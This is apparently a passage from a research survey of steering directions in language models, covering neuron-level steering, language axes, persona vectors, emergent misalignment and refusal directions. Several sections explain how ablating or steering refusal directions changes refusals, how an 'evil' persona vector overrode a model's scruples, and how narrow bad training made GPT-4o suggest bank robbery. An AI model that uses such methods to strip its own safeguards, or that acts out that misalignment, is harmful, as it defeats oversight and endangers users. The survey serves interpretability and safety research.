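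DSI therefore refines the set. It adds sᵢdᵢ to each neuron and adjusts the strengths sᵢ to make the right answers more probable on the training prompts, allowing only a fixed number of strengths to be nonzero. At each of up to 50 steps, it recalculates the effects with the current intervention in place, and neurons can leave or join the set. The search runs ten times from different starting points.

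The researchers tested DSI on 12 tasks. In six, the answer isn't in the prompt (for example, naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense). In the other six, it is (for example, picking out the fruit from "date, penguin, reindeer"). They compared DSI with function vectors, which are dense steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of influential attention heads, then added to the residual stream. The table gives average accuracy on new prompts without examples, counting only the first token of each answer. In each cell, the first figure is for tasks whose answer isn't in the prompt, and the second is for tasks whose answer is.

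| Intervention | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 3 (8B) | Gemma 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% / 28% | 4% / 3% | 1% / 12% |
| Function vector, best layer | 57% / 63% | 33% / 43% | not tested |
| 64 neurons, unrefined | 66% / 73% | 53% / 65% | 72% / 74% |
| 64 neurons, refined | 89% / 98% | 87% / 98% | 86% / 96% |
| 2,560–4,096 neurons, refined | 90% / 99% | 89% / 99% | 89% / 99% |

With 64 neurons, DSI often did as well as putting ten examples in the prompt, and on some tasks 4 to 32 neurons were enough. Sets of 64 or more neurons from a single layer also worked, but smaller sets did much better when spread across layers.

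The large lead over function vectors probably has little to do with sparsity, since using thousands of neurons worked slightly better. DSI fits its strengths to the right answers for each task, while a function vector is only an average. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering open-ended text towards a given concept, DSI performed about as well as recent dense methods when it could use as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and also when it could use only 1,024, roughly a third to a half as many. Scores fell with fewer neurons, but DSI was still on a par with dense baselines at 64.

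Ernst and colleagues describe their sets as fewer than 0.1% of neurons. By "neurons" they mean the individual numbers that attention heads output at the last token position. Qwen 3 has 147,456 of these (36 layers × 32 heads × 128 numbers per head), so 0.1% is about 147 neurons. The same percentage is about 86 neurons in Llama 3.2 and 70 in Gemma 3. A set of 64 is therefore between 0.04% and 0.09% of the total, depending on the model. These totals exclude MLP neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 of those in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model than any of these three. The percentage is small largely because the total is large, and 64 separately tuned numbers are more than a few.

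The number of neurons isn't the number of variables either. For a given task, DSI adds the same 64 amounts on every prompt, so we could also describe the intervention as a single direction across several layers. The axes are somewhat arbitrary, as in the residual stream, because no nonlinear function acts separately on each number a head outputs. Rotating them would usually spread the same intervention over many more neurons.

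A set of neurons that can induce a task may also not be the set the model normally uses, because DSI chooses neurons only for their ability to induce the task. The refined sets overlap only partly with the unrefined ones, which can also induce many of the tasks, so there may be several ways to induce the same task. To test whether the 64 neurons are necessary, one could give the model its ten examples, ablate those neurons and see whether it can still do the task. If it can, the examples must also work through other neurons.

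Some evidence suggests that the choice of neurons isn't arbitrary. Ernst and colleagues took 150 AxBench concepts that DSI had steered successfully in Gemma-2-9B, using 256 neurons for each, and grouped them by how many neurons they shared. Most of the groups made sense. For example, concepts about science were grouped together, as were concepts about informal speech. But 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so a sizeable part of each set probably helped steer text in general.

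In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small set of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B was both sufficient and necessary for matching a verb to its subject, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". With about 200 neurons running normally and all the other MLP neurons fixed at their averages, the model preferred the right verb almost as strongly as usual. Fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of the preference. The count of 200 treats the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons.

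The averages still contain whatever the test sentences have in common, such as that a verb comes next. So the 200 neurons are the ones that distinguish singular from plural, and producing any verb may take many more. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as identifying the state a city is in, and steering these neurons changed which capital the model named.

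## Which behaviours follow a single direction?

Ernst and colleagues had to fit the strength of each neuron to the right answers in order to switch on a task. For some behaviours, researchers can get a working direction just by subtracting one average activation from another. Refusing harmful requests is the best-known example, and researchers have since tested several others.

### Asking a question instead of answering

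When a user requests something slightly odd, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend, a model may output a clarifying question instead of the reply. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) calls this a derail. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B derailed on 42 of 100 such requests, based on labels from a panel of language models.

Jalal-Kamali recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. The direction is the difference in means between the prompts that led to derails and the rest, taken at layer 40 of 80. Half of the prompts supplied the direction and the other half tested it. Adding α times the direction at every token changed the derail rate as follows:

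| α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derails | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

A typical activation at this layer has a length of about 12, so the strongest pushes were about as long as a typical activation. A smaller push of α = −3 still lowered the rate from 40% to 16%.

Ablating the direction at all 80 layers reduced derails from 21 to 9 of the 50 test prompts. When the two halves swapped roles, derails fell from 23 to 5. Ablating a random direction left 19 derails in the first test and 23 in the second. The random ablation changed the wording of most answers, so it wasn't too weak to affect the model. The steering test had no random control. The two halves gave much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.82.

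Some derails survived the ablation, so the model can still produce them when this direction carries no information. But the strongest negative push eliminated them in the half where Jalal-Kamali tried it. The results may differ because ablation sets the projection to zero, which may not be its usual value on prompts the model answers.

It's less clear what the direction represents. A classifier using the activations of a much smaller Llama model, which hadn't written any of these responses, could predict the derails with 72% accuracy, compared with 87% for the large model. Both figures give derails and other responses equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. Part of what the large model represents is therefore probably the prompt's ambiguity. All 100 prompts also had the same kind of mildly misguided premise, and nobody has checked whether the direction makes the model ask questions about, say,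 an unclear programming task.

### Choosing a language

We can identify a text's language very accurately from a model's activations, but the model may not use this information to choose the language of its answer. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested whether two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, use it this way.

Srivastav collected activations on 20,000 pairs of matching sentences from United Nations documents and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. The "language axis" at each layer is whichever of the top 150 directions best separates the two languages. Steering then uses

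h′ = h + αΔd

where d is the axis and Δ is the average distance between the two languages along it. At α = 1, the push is as large as the normal difference between, say, English and Chinese text.

Steering Qwen at layer 18 of 24 with α = 5 raised the share of Chinese characters in its answers to English prompts from 0% to 99.4%. Random vectors of the same length raised it to only 2.7%. Steering the other way cut the share in answers to Chinese prompts from 89% to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for random vectors. The method also switched answers between English and Spanish, which share a script, so the axis does more than select a script. Llama was more fragile, and random vectors sometimes changed its language at late layers.

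To work well, steering usually had to move the activations two or three times the normal distance between the languages, which put them outside the range that ordinary text produces. The output often kept its meaning. For example, Llama refused a harmful request in Spanish, and after steering it refused in English. But when Qwen correctly stated in Chinese that Bob Dylan had won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, a version of the answer steered into English denied it.

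The ablation results are weaker. Removing the axis at an early or middle layer of Qwen didn't make its answers to Chinese prompts any less Chinese. Only ablation at the final layer had a large effect, reducing the share of Chinese characters to 17.6% as the model switched to English. The results for Llama were similar. But by the final layer, the axis may largely reflect the scores of Chinese and English tokens, which would make it part of the output rather than an upstream variable. Srivastav also ablated only one layer at a time, so later layers could have recovered the language from other directions. Ablation didn't remove the language completely, particularly for Spanish.

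Information about language can be recovered even after several language directions are removed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) estimated sets of language directions in four models, projected them out, and trained new classifiers on what remained. These still identified which of 11 languages a maths problem was in with over 99.7% accuracy. Classifiers trained before the projection did far worse in three of the models, with accuracy as low as 24% when ten directions were removed. Someone who tested only the old classifiers might have concluded that the language information was gone.

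Punglia and colleagues also checked a claim that suppressing language directions in a model's middle layers helps it reason. In Qwen2.5-7B, one such intervention raised accuracy on maths problems from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the requested language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the requested language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Removing just one direction raised this share slightly, to 64.2%. Writing the prompt's worked examples in English, without changing the activations, raised accuracy by a similar amount, but even fewer answers were in the requested language. So the apparent improvement in reasoning may come mostly from moving the model towards a language it handles better.

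Language therefore appears to be a variable that one direction can set but that many directions record.

### Character traits

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same method to character traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and evil, and called the resulting directions persona vectors. To find the vector for a trait, they instruct a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, average the activations over each response, and take the difference in means between the two sets of responses.

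The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two uses of the vector besides adding a trait: subtracting it to suppress a trait that training has introduced, and tracking the projection onto it to notice a change in character.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested persona vectors on 53 traits, using another language model to score how strongly each response showed the trait. By their criteria, 28 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Scores rose most for styles such as hyperbole, which the models rarely show by default. Most of the other traits, such as patience and resourcefulness, already scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering, so the vectors had little room to raise them. The directions might still matter for those traits, but Zeng and colleagues didn't systematically test whether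 steering could lower the scores. They also didn't test random vectors, so it's unclear how much of any gain depended on using that trait's vector.

Zeng and colleagues couldn't extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b by the usual method because the model refused to write the evil examples. They instead extracted one from a version that someone had retrained to be less scrupulous. When they added it to the original model, the average evil score reached 62 out of 100. Some responses still ended in refusal after the model's written reasoning identified where the answer was heading. A direction can therefore have a strong effect on a model, but later reasoning can still override it.

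The vectors didn't always combine well. Zeng and colleagues added the vectors for every pair of 19 general traits to Qwen3-8B at full strength. In 64 of the 171 pairs, both traits stayed strong, but in 40 pairs both fell by more than 20 points. Adding two vectors also pushes the model further than adding one, which may explain some of these failures. A single vector can also affect more than its own trait. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, though the effect on carelessness was smaller.

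*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the directions along which characters differ in general. The researchers had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed a vector for each role. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the vectors. The main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles that resemble an ordinary AI assistant, and it was much the same in all three models. A small number of directions therefore captured most of the variation among characters, but the components of this "persona space" explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary conversations.

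Lu and colleagues then defined an Assistant Axis as the difference between the model's default activation and its average activation over the roles. Pushing models away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim a human past or a new name, and very strong pushes often produced mystical prose. Pushing towards the assistant end made them less likely to go along with jailbreaks, here prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by asking it to play a harmful character.

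Constant steering would change every response, so they instead stopped the projection from falling too low:

h′ = h − min(h·v − τ, 0)v

Here v has length 1 and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ = 5, the formula adds 3v when the projection is 2 and nothing when it is 7. Applying this at 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80, cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The jailbreaks had worked 65% to 88% of the time, so roughly a quarter or more of attempts must still have succeeded.

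A single projection leaves out a lot about a character. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen was more willing to help with harmful requests after playing a demon than after playing an angel. If the model is far enough from the assistant to take on a harmful character, other variables seem to determine whether it does.

### When narrow training makes a model broadly bad

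A model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer sometimes behaves badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, when OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. A single variable would explain this, because training that increased something like "be malicious" would affect the model's answers on every subject.

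Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for such a variable using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad answers, steered with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest feature, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

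Wang and colleagues chose the feature for its steering effect, so its activity without steering is better evidence than that effect that training works through it. In their main set of experiments, the increase in this activity after training perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

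The ten features had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate about facts, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did make it less accurate. The models trained on different bad data also misbehaved in different ways, and no model's misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activity fell during the same training. One of them is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, while incoherence stayed below 1%. But subtracting features of this kind from the original model often did little to make it misaligned. Restoring a feature can therefore correct a behaviour even when removing it doesn't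 cause that behaviour. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* partly reproduced the 2025 findings in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Soligo and colleagues had proposed a simpler explanation in 2025. They subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones to get a single direction. Ablating this direction made that model less misaligned, along with models trained on other bad data. Directions from different models were also similar, with most cosine similarities above 0.8.

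According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), this agreement depends on the training data having a similar format. In the model Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while the direction from insecure computer code was nearly perpendicular to the medical one, at −0.04. The version trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Li and colleagues don't compare this with ablating a random direction, so the increase might not be specific to the code direction, but ablating a shared direction for misalignment should have lowered the rate.

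They also found that misalignment was worst on prompts that resembled the training data. Before any bad training, they measured how far each test prompt's activation was from the average activation on the training prompts, and they grouped the test prompts by this distance. After the training, closer groups got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. If bad training simply turned up a general "evil" variable, it's hard to see why distance would matter so much.

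Models trained on similar kinds of bad advice may share more than a direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on different kinds of harmful advice. For each, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far copying one head's output into the original model moved it along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs, and did the same with random heads from the same layers:

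| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but the chosen heads clearly did better than random ones in the finance and sports models. Much of the misalignment remained in the medical model. All three models were trained on advice, so the result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that insecure code leads to a different direction.

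Emergent misalignment may be less regular than the early work suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data can determine whether it appears. A direction that explains emergent misalignment in one model may therefore be irrelevant to another model that doesn't develop it.

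### How reliable is steering?

By 2024, several studies had found directions for sentiment and truthfulness in language models, and Zou and colleagues had used an honesty direction to improve answers on TruthfulQA. But these directions are less reliable across individual prompts and ways of running a model. Zhang's averaged sentiment direction left large errors on single prompts, and Huang and Qi found that steering had little effect during a model's silent reasoning.

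Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering vectors shifted many behaviours in the intended direction on average, but on some inputs they had no effect or made the behaviour less likely. Some behaviours hardly responded, and the vectors often worked less well when the prompts changed.

Steering with an averaged direction can backfire on some questions. Suppose we take two questions, subtract the activation for one answer from the activation for the other in each, and average the differences. If the differences are +3 and −1 along some axis, the average is +1. Adding it helps on the first question but pushes the second the wrong way.

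Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked whether one could predict such failures from the activations used to build the vector. The experiments covered 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, each tested with two-choice questions. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual questions pointed in similar directions. For instance, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with that average. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average and so give the same steering vector, but it represents them much less well, since their cosine similarity with it is only 0.45.

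Braun also found that steering worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed well-separated groups along the vector. If the groups overlap heavily, the same projection can go with either answer, so moving along the vector doesn't clearly change one into the other. Braun concludes that the vectors fail when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Zhang's multiple-choice experiments fit this explanation, since steering worked with each question's own direction but not with the average direction.

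Braun compared seven types of training prompt. They produced noticeably different vectors for the same behaviour, but the vectors worked about equally well and tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that reliability depends more on the behaviour than on the wording used to find its direction. However, *VSPO* (2026) cites evidence that results can be very sensitive to the layer, the strength of the push and how researchers construct the vector.

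Even a meaningless change to a prompt can greatly affect how harmful a model's answers are. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight questions and put them to four models with emergent misalignment. The average harmfulness score for the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. They tested whether projections onto a misalignment direction like Soligo and colleagues' could predict these changes. The rank correlation was 0.69 in Qwen3.5-27B but −0.06 in Gemma 3 27B. A direction fitted to each model's harmfulness scores on other prompts did better, with correlations of 0.75 in Qwen and 0.55 in Gemma.

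## Why do different directions produce the same behaviour?

Most researchers who run steering experiments stop once they find a direction that works. Those who keep looking often find others, some of them quite different from the first. They have studied refusal most closely.

### One refusal direction or several?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction also passed their test of necessity. However, they chose it as the most effective of many candidates, computed at every layer and several token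 positions, so their results don't show that it is the only direction that works.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to look for more. They wanted whole regions in which every direction controls refusal, and they described these regions as cones. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with each λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

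where the b's are perpendicular directions. With two of them, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between b₁ and b₂. It includes 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ but not −b₁, which would push the model away from refusing.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone. The worst of these directions became less effective as the cone gained dimensions, and this happened faster in smaller models. The researchers suggest that a wider residual stream has room for more directions that affect refusal.

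A model can have a many-dimensional cone of directions that cause refusal even if it has only one variable for refusal. Suppose it refuses whenever its activation's projection onto a single direction d exceeds some threshold. Five mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with d. Pushing the activation far enough along any of them, or along any other direction in the cone they form, will then cause a refusal.

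The tests of necessity are harder to explain this way. If the five directions contribute equally to the projection onto d, ablating one lowers that projection by only a fifth. This would change the model's behaviour only if the projection had barely exceeded the threshold.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

If two directions r and v are perpendicular, ablating v has no effect on the projection onto r, because r·v = 0:

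r·(h − (h·v)v) = r·h

This is true only at the layer where we intervene, because a later layer can use the projection onto one direction to change the projection onto the other. Suppose an activation has a projection of 3 onto v and 1 onto r, and the next layer adds the first number to the second. The projection onto r becomes 4, but it stays at 1 if we ablate v first.

Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, but ablating either one still changed how strongly later layers represented the other. They therefore proposed a stricter standard than perpendicularity: two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

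Even with a penalty for violating this standard, Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that affected refusal more than random ones did. The directions' effects accumulated when the researchers combined them, which is evidence that they act through partly separate mechanisms. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last, either because the search was harder or because the model had few left to find. The researchers trained all the directions on the same target responses, so they may have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of refusal.

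### Many reasons to refuse, one effect

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete or assumes that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

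Directions this different could still have a lot in common. If each is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and the individual parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other, then two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 each have a cosine similarity of √0.5, or about 0.71, with the shared part.

Steering suggests that the directions share something. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% of the harmful requests and 93% of the harmless ones. These similar scores are limited evidence, because any steering strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything will produce about the same score. Weaker steering also had broadly similar effects, although some of the directions that weren't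 about safety took effect more gradually. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which had essentially no effect, leaving the refusal rates at 50% and 47%.

The directions differed more in how they made the models refuse. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find a small core of features active in all kinds of refusal, and many specific to one or a few kinds. Steering with the top ten features for each kind also increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

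Testing whether each direction was necessary for refusal distinguished them better. In Gemma, ablating any one direction affected at most 14% of refusals in a pool containing all the kinds of refusal. So although each direction could switch refusal on, most refusals didn't depend on it.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes two possible explanations for this. A model might have separate mechanisms for different refusals, or it might have separate detectors that feed one shared mechanism. In Gemma 2 9B, one group of features made the model object to harmful content, and another made it deflect more vaguely. Ablating the second group had an effect as early as layer 9, while ablating the first had an effect only at layer 20. This suggests that the two groups start out separate, but they could still feed a shared mechanism in later layers.

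Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) provide more direct evidence of convergence in *What Drives Representation Steering?*. They made refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B in three ways, one by taking a difference in means and two by training on example responses. The cosine similarities between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced which of the model's later connections carried each vector's effect to the output.

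Cheng and colleagues found that about a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Roughly 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for one vector also appeared in a larger circuit for another. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, while a random circuit of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. Vectors that look quite different at the layer where researchers add them can therefore act through much the same later computation. Cheng and colleagues tested only one steering layer in each model, so other layers might give a different result.

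Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, count directions differently, calling a behaviour one-dimensional if a single direction controls it about as well as a larger set. Refusal of harmful requests met this standard in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, even though different methods found distinct directions that worked about equally well. A behaviour can therefore be one-dimensional in this sense even when several different directions would each control it.

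By contrast, sets of five directions didn't reliably control refusal when a prompt told the models to refuse every request. Ablation hardly changed Llama's refusals, and Qwen's answers became incoherent. This may mean that following an instruction to refuse is more complicated than refusing because a request is harmful. But Wang and colleagues also used different activations to find the two sets of directions, taking them from the end of the prompt for harmful requests and from the end of the finished response for general refusal. The later activations may simply contain less of what the model uses to decide whether to answer.

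One direction can therefore be enough to control refusal, as Arditi and colleagues found, but it isn't the only one that works, as Wollschläger and colleagues pointed out. We don't yet know how much of the difference between these directions remains in the later layers. Much of it seems to have disappeared by the time the model settles whether to refuse, but some of it still affects how the model words the refusal.

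### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors for writing code

In a much more extreme example, a 2024 experiment found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that could each make Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code. The residual stream of this small chat model has 2,048 dimensions.

The search started from a vector of length 7 that, when added at layer 8, made the model answer an ordinary question with Python code. The experimenter recorded the average activation this produced at layer 16, then used gradient descent to find a new vector that produced nearly the same average. After each step of gradient descent, the program removed any part of the new vector that lay along the original or along a vector it had already found, so each vector found left one fewer dimension for the next search.

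The program found 1,558 vectors before the rest shrank to zero. Most of them, into the 800s, made the model write code, usually Python and often broken. By about the 1,000th, most produced either ordinary refusals or other kinds of answer.

The new vectors had a length of about 20, much longer than the original. Some of them stopped producing code when the experimenter shortened them to 7. Averages of the vectors also mostly failed to produce code, which seemed strange if all the vectors represented "write code". A reader pointed out that the average of perpendicular vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves. The average of n such vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, so an average of eight has length about 7. When the experimenter scaled the averages back up, they produced code.

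| Vector added | Approximate length | Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | Yes |
| One of the later vectors | 20 | Yes |
| The same vector, shortened | 7 | No |
| Average of the first 2 | 14 | Sometimes |
| Average of the first 3 | 12 | No |
| Average of the first 20 | 4.5 | No |
| Averages, scaled back up | 20 | Yes |

One possible explanation is that the model stores common concepts redundantly. It might have several directions for code and use whichever interferes least with the other features present. If so, rarer concepts should have fewer working vectors. But the experimenter found around 800 working vectors for talking like an alien and for posing a science problem too. These had seemed to run out sooner until the experimenter read more of the outputs. Eight hundred also seems like far more copies than redundancy would require.

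The vectors might instead be unnatural inputs that happen to have the right effect. They are long, which is some evidence for this, but the search didn't penalize length and might have found shorter ones if it had. The vectors also worked on prompts that the search hadn't used, which is less likely if their effect is a fluke. A good test would be to check whether the model's activations have large projections onto these vectors when it writes code normally, but nobody reported doing this.

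### Could they all overlap with one direction?

A third explanation is that the model is sensitive to one direction, and every working vector overlaps with it slightly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a small example with two directions, one from a probe for refusal and the other from a sparse autoencoder feature. Their cosine similarity was 0.25, and pushing along the probe's direction raised the feature's activity a quarter as fast as pushing along the feature's own direction. A push four times as long along the probe's direction would raise it by the same amount. Both directions could turn wrong answers into refusals, and their effects on behaviour were indistinguishable.

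There is a limit to how many perpendicular vectors can overlap with the same direction. Let d be a direction, and let n perpendicular directions each have a cosine similarity of c with it. Each of them accounts for c² of the squared length of d. Since the squared length of d is 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives

nc² ≤ 1

If c is 0.3, there is room for only 11 such directions. For 800, c can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035.

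Longer vectors can make up for such a small overlap. A vector of length 20 with a cosine similarity of 0.035 moves the activation 20 × 0.035 = 0.7 along d. The original vector has length 7, so it would need a cosine similarity of 0.1 to move the activation as far. This would explain why the new vectors had to be longer and why shortening them made them fail.

However, an overlap of 0.035 isn't much more than chance. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and d is typically about ±1/√2048, or ±0.022. About one random direction in 18 has a cosine similarity of at least 0.035 with d. If overlap with d were all that mattered, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should make the model write code.

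The averages are an even bigger problem. If each vector moves the activation 0.7 along d, their average also moves it 0.7 along d, however short the average is. The average of the first 20 should therefore have produced code without any rescaling, but it didn't.

The table fits better if the model responds to the total length of a push within a large set of directions. Suppose the later layers add up the squares of the projections onto the 800 vectors and switch to code when the total passes about 200. A push of 20 along any one vector gives 400. The average of two gives 200, the average of three gives 133, and the average of twenty gives 20. Scaling an average back up to length 20 gives 400. This matches every row except the first, where the original vector worked with a squared length of only 49 and would need a larger weight in the sum. The rule is fitted to a handful of outputs, but it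 illustrates how a nonlinear network could respond to hundreds of perpendicular vectors without a separate variable for each.

Another reader steered the prompt "How do I feed the cat?" with different code vectors and found that they led to very similar activations at layer 16, whereas random vectors led to dissimilar ones. The search had trained the code vectors to have similar effects at layer 16, but the similarity carried over to this unrelated prompt. The layers in between evidently turn many different vectors into nearly the same activations. So the number of directions may be 800 when counted at layer 8 but far lower at layer 16.

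### When behaviour can't pick out one vector

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that behaviour alone can never determine the true steering vector. They call a vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from longer or shorter versions of it, has the same effect on the outputs for every prompt and steering strength.

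Their main argument uses the null space of the Jacobian J. This is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, meaning pushes that, to first order, have no effect on the output. For any such v₀,

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, suppose a network's output is h₁ + h₂ and it ignores h₃. Adding (1, 0, 0) raises the output by 1, and so does adding (1, 0, 5) or (2, −1, 0). If the null space contains any nonzero vector, there are infinitely many equivalents.

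A real model may not have such a null space. If a model has 4,000 dimensions in its residual stream and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, J has far more rows than columns, so every direction could affect some score. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect most directions to have very little effect. This is plausible, but it would make the vectors only approximately equivalent.

To leave the network's behaviour unchanged, a vector also has to be in the null space on every prompt. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂ on one prompt, h₁ + h₃ on another and h₂ + h₃ on a third. Adding a nonzero vector to h can leave one or two of these outputs unchanged, but only the zero vector leaves all three unchanged.

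Venkatesh and Kurapath's second argument doesn't need a null space. If the activation space has no privileged basis, we can transform the activations with an invertible matrix A and adjust the later weights to match. The steering vector v then becomes Av, and the outputs stay the same. But this compares two networks with different weights, so it doesn't provide a second steering vector for a model whose weights are fixed, as they acknowledge.

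They tested the idea on formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector and added a random vector perpendicular to it. This changed the steered text's scores by an average of only 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama. Steering with the random perpendicular vector alone gave 96% to 101% of the difference-in-means vector's score.

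These results are weaker than they look. Venkatesh and Kurapath chose a perpendicular part that left the total length about the same, so that part must have been short. For example, adding a perpendicular part a tenth as long as v makes the vector only 0.5% longer and barely changes its direction. The near-perfect scores for random vectors also have a simpler explanation. Qwen's formality scores were between about 0.92 and 0.96 out of 1 at every steering strength, including zero, so two vectors with no effect would also appear equivalent.

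The scores came from word lists and features such as sentence length, so they could easily miss real differences. Venkatesh and Kurapath had also predicted that the scores under the two vectors would be highly correlated across outputs, but the correlations were only 0.02 to 0.41. And a random perpendicular vector usually isn't in the null space, so the experiment doesn't directly test the proof.

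The mathematical point still matters, because a researcher who judges vectors only by behaviour needs some further reason to prefer one of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath discuss several assumptions that could supply it:

- The underlying traits vary independently. A method called independent component analysis can then separate them, but the researcher needs carefully chosen prompts, since polite text, for example, also tends to be formal.
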